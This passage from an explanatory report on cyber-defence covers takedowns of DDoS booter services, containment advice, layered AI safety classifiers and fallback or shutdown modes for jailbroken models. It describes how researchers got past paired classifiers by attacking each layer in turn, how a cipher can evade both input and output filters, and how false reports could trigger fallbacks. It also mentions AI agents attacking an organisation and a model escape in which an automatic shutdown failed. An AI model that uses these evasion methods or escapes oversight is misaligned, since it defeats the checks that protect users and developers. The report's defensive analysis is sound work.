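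The operations were about 20 weeks apart, but attacks recovered within six weeks. Even if the seizures caused the whole drop and it lasted the full six weeks, they prevented only about 6 to 12 per cent of attacks between the two operations. To keep attacks down, police would have had to act about every six weeks, and each operation would have had to work as well as the one in December.

Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had already come back from the December seizures. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators, much as a heatwave kills the most sensitive corals. The remaining operators also learned to recover faster. After registering a new web address, they took a median of eight hours to get back online in December but only two in May.

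Search advertisements were cheaper and had a longer effect. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on advertisements warning people that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed level for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, so this kind of deterrence probably has to be continuous.

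Takedowns may also have benefits that attack counts don't measure. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary by the researchers, argues that turning booters from easy tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would already be a success. The researchers saw fewer claims in online forums that booters were legal, and some operators gave up.

AI companies could try something similar against services that resell access to jailbroken models. A company can cut off accounts on its own servers much faster than police can seize a website. But if the sellers come back within a day or two, as the booters did, the company has to keep finding and banning them. It also cannot cut off a service that runs its own copy of an open model.

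### Limiting what an attacker can do

Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, told a conference in November that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI", according to Coker. He wants them to measure how quickly they can limit an attack rather than how quickly they can patch. His advice includes letting computers run only approved programs, giving each AI agent only the access it needs, and checking data before it leaves a device. These measures can stop an attack that uses a previously unknown flaw. For example, tricking an employee into opening a malicious file achieves much less if the laptop won't run unapproved programs.

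In O'Brien's own example, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that reports security flaws, in September 2026. Staff detected the attack after 19 minutes, but the response began 19 hours later and took another nine hours to contain the threat. About two-thirds of the delay passed before the response began. Faster detection would have saved only minutes, while staff on call or an automatic disconnection might have saved most of a day.

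O'Brien's employer, Symantec, sells security products, so it benefits if customers follow this advice. Limiting the damage doesn't replace patching, because an unpatched flaw lets attackers keep looking for a way around the limits. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends both. In its May guidance, it advises organisations that can't patch everything to start with systems exposed to the internet. It also warns that "patching alone will not always suffice" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*), because some old products no longer receive updates. It asks vendors to use designs that contain the damage when a program fails, such as hardware that restricts which parts of memory a program can use.

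In July the centre joined agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States in more drastic advice for power stations, water companies and other vital services. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) tells operators to identify their vital systems, map every connection to them and choose points where staff can cut those connections. Services could then keep running even if attackers took over the operator's office network. According to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, operators should be ready to stay isolated for three months, but they should first reduce their outside connections gradually and isolate fully only as a last resort.

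During three months of isolation, engineers can't monitor or repair the equipment remotely, and updates are harder to deliver, so a backlog builds up before reconnection. AI developers also use isolation. OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access, which should limit what an agent can reach if other controls fail. However, this makes it harder to train agents for work on the open web.

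### Layers that fail together

A second safeguard can protect a system while the first has an open jailbreak. The developer who needs five days to build each fix and releases fixes daily has no open jailbreak 69 per cent of the time. If the developer adds a second classifier that is just as reliable, and its jailbreaks arise independently of the first's, at least one of the two has no open jailbreak 91 per cent of the time. To reach that figure with one classifier, the developer would have to cut the average repair time from five and a half days to about a day and a half.

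This advantage shrinks quickly if the layers share weaknesses. If each layer is open 10 per cent of the time, two independent layers are both open 1 per cent of the time, and three are all open 0.1 per cent. But if a shared weakness opens every layer at once 5 per cent of the time, and the rest of each layer's failures are independent, two layers are both open 5.3 per cent of the time and three are all open 5.0 per cent, so the third layer adds almost no protection.

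Layers can share weaknesses even when different people build them. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of the same program, which students at two universities had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers had made similar mistakes. AI safeguards have even more in common when developers train them on the same examples or start from the same model. If a user asks a question in a cipher and gets the answer in the same cipher, the classifier that screens requests and the one that screens answers may both fail to decode it.

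Layered defences have worked well in tests on language models, as with Anthropic's first classifiers. But attackers can attack the layers one at a time. In 2025 Ian McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI built a system in which one classifier screened requests to a model and another screened its answers. Ordinary attacks failed on every request in a set of extremely dangerous ones. The researchers then found ways past each part separately and combined them into an attack that succeeded on 71 per cent of the same requests.

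Suppose three layers each let through one attempt in 1,000 at random. An attacker would need about a billion attempts to get past all three at once, but only about 3,000 to find a way past each in turn. Attacking the layers in turn requires knowing which one blocked an attempt, so developers can make it harder by showing the same refusal message whichever layer responds. That also makes it harder for honest users to work out why the system refused their request.

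### Fallback modes and shutdowns

A fallback mode keeps a service running in a restricted form while staff repair it. After discovering a serious jailbreak, a developer might block more requests on the affected subject, send them to a weaker model (as Anthropic already does for Fable 5), or stop the model from using tools. But a fallback that starts only when someone notices a jailbreak can't prevent the harm done before then.

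Suppose a serious jailbreak appears every 50 days and takes five days to fix, so the fallback is on for about a tenth of the time. If the fallback blocks one in 20 harmless requests, users lose one request in 200 overall. If the model were shut down for those five days instead, they would lose one in ten. Shutdown, as in the Fable 5 suspension, is safer because it also stops undiscovered jailbreaks. It makes sense when even a few harmful answers could do great damage, or when staff can't tell how much a jailbreak has unlocked.

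If a fallback is too easy to trigger, attackers could use it to disrupt the service. They could keep the service in restricted mode by submitting a stream of false reports, or reports of real but trivial jailbreaks. Developers therefore need to check quickly how serious each report is, and perhaps restrict only the affected subject or accounts.

Staff also need to know that the fallback works. OpenAI's automatic shutdown, for example, failed during the September escape. For ordinary computer systems, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* similarly reports advice to practise switching to backup systems, shutting down, restarting and rebuilding from backups, rather than rely on a written plan alone. These drills interrupt normal work, but they let the organisation measure its recovery time before an attack.
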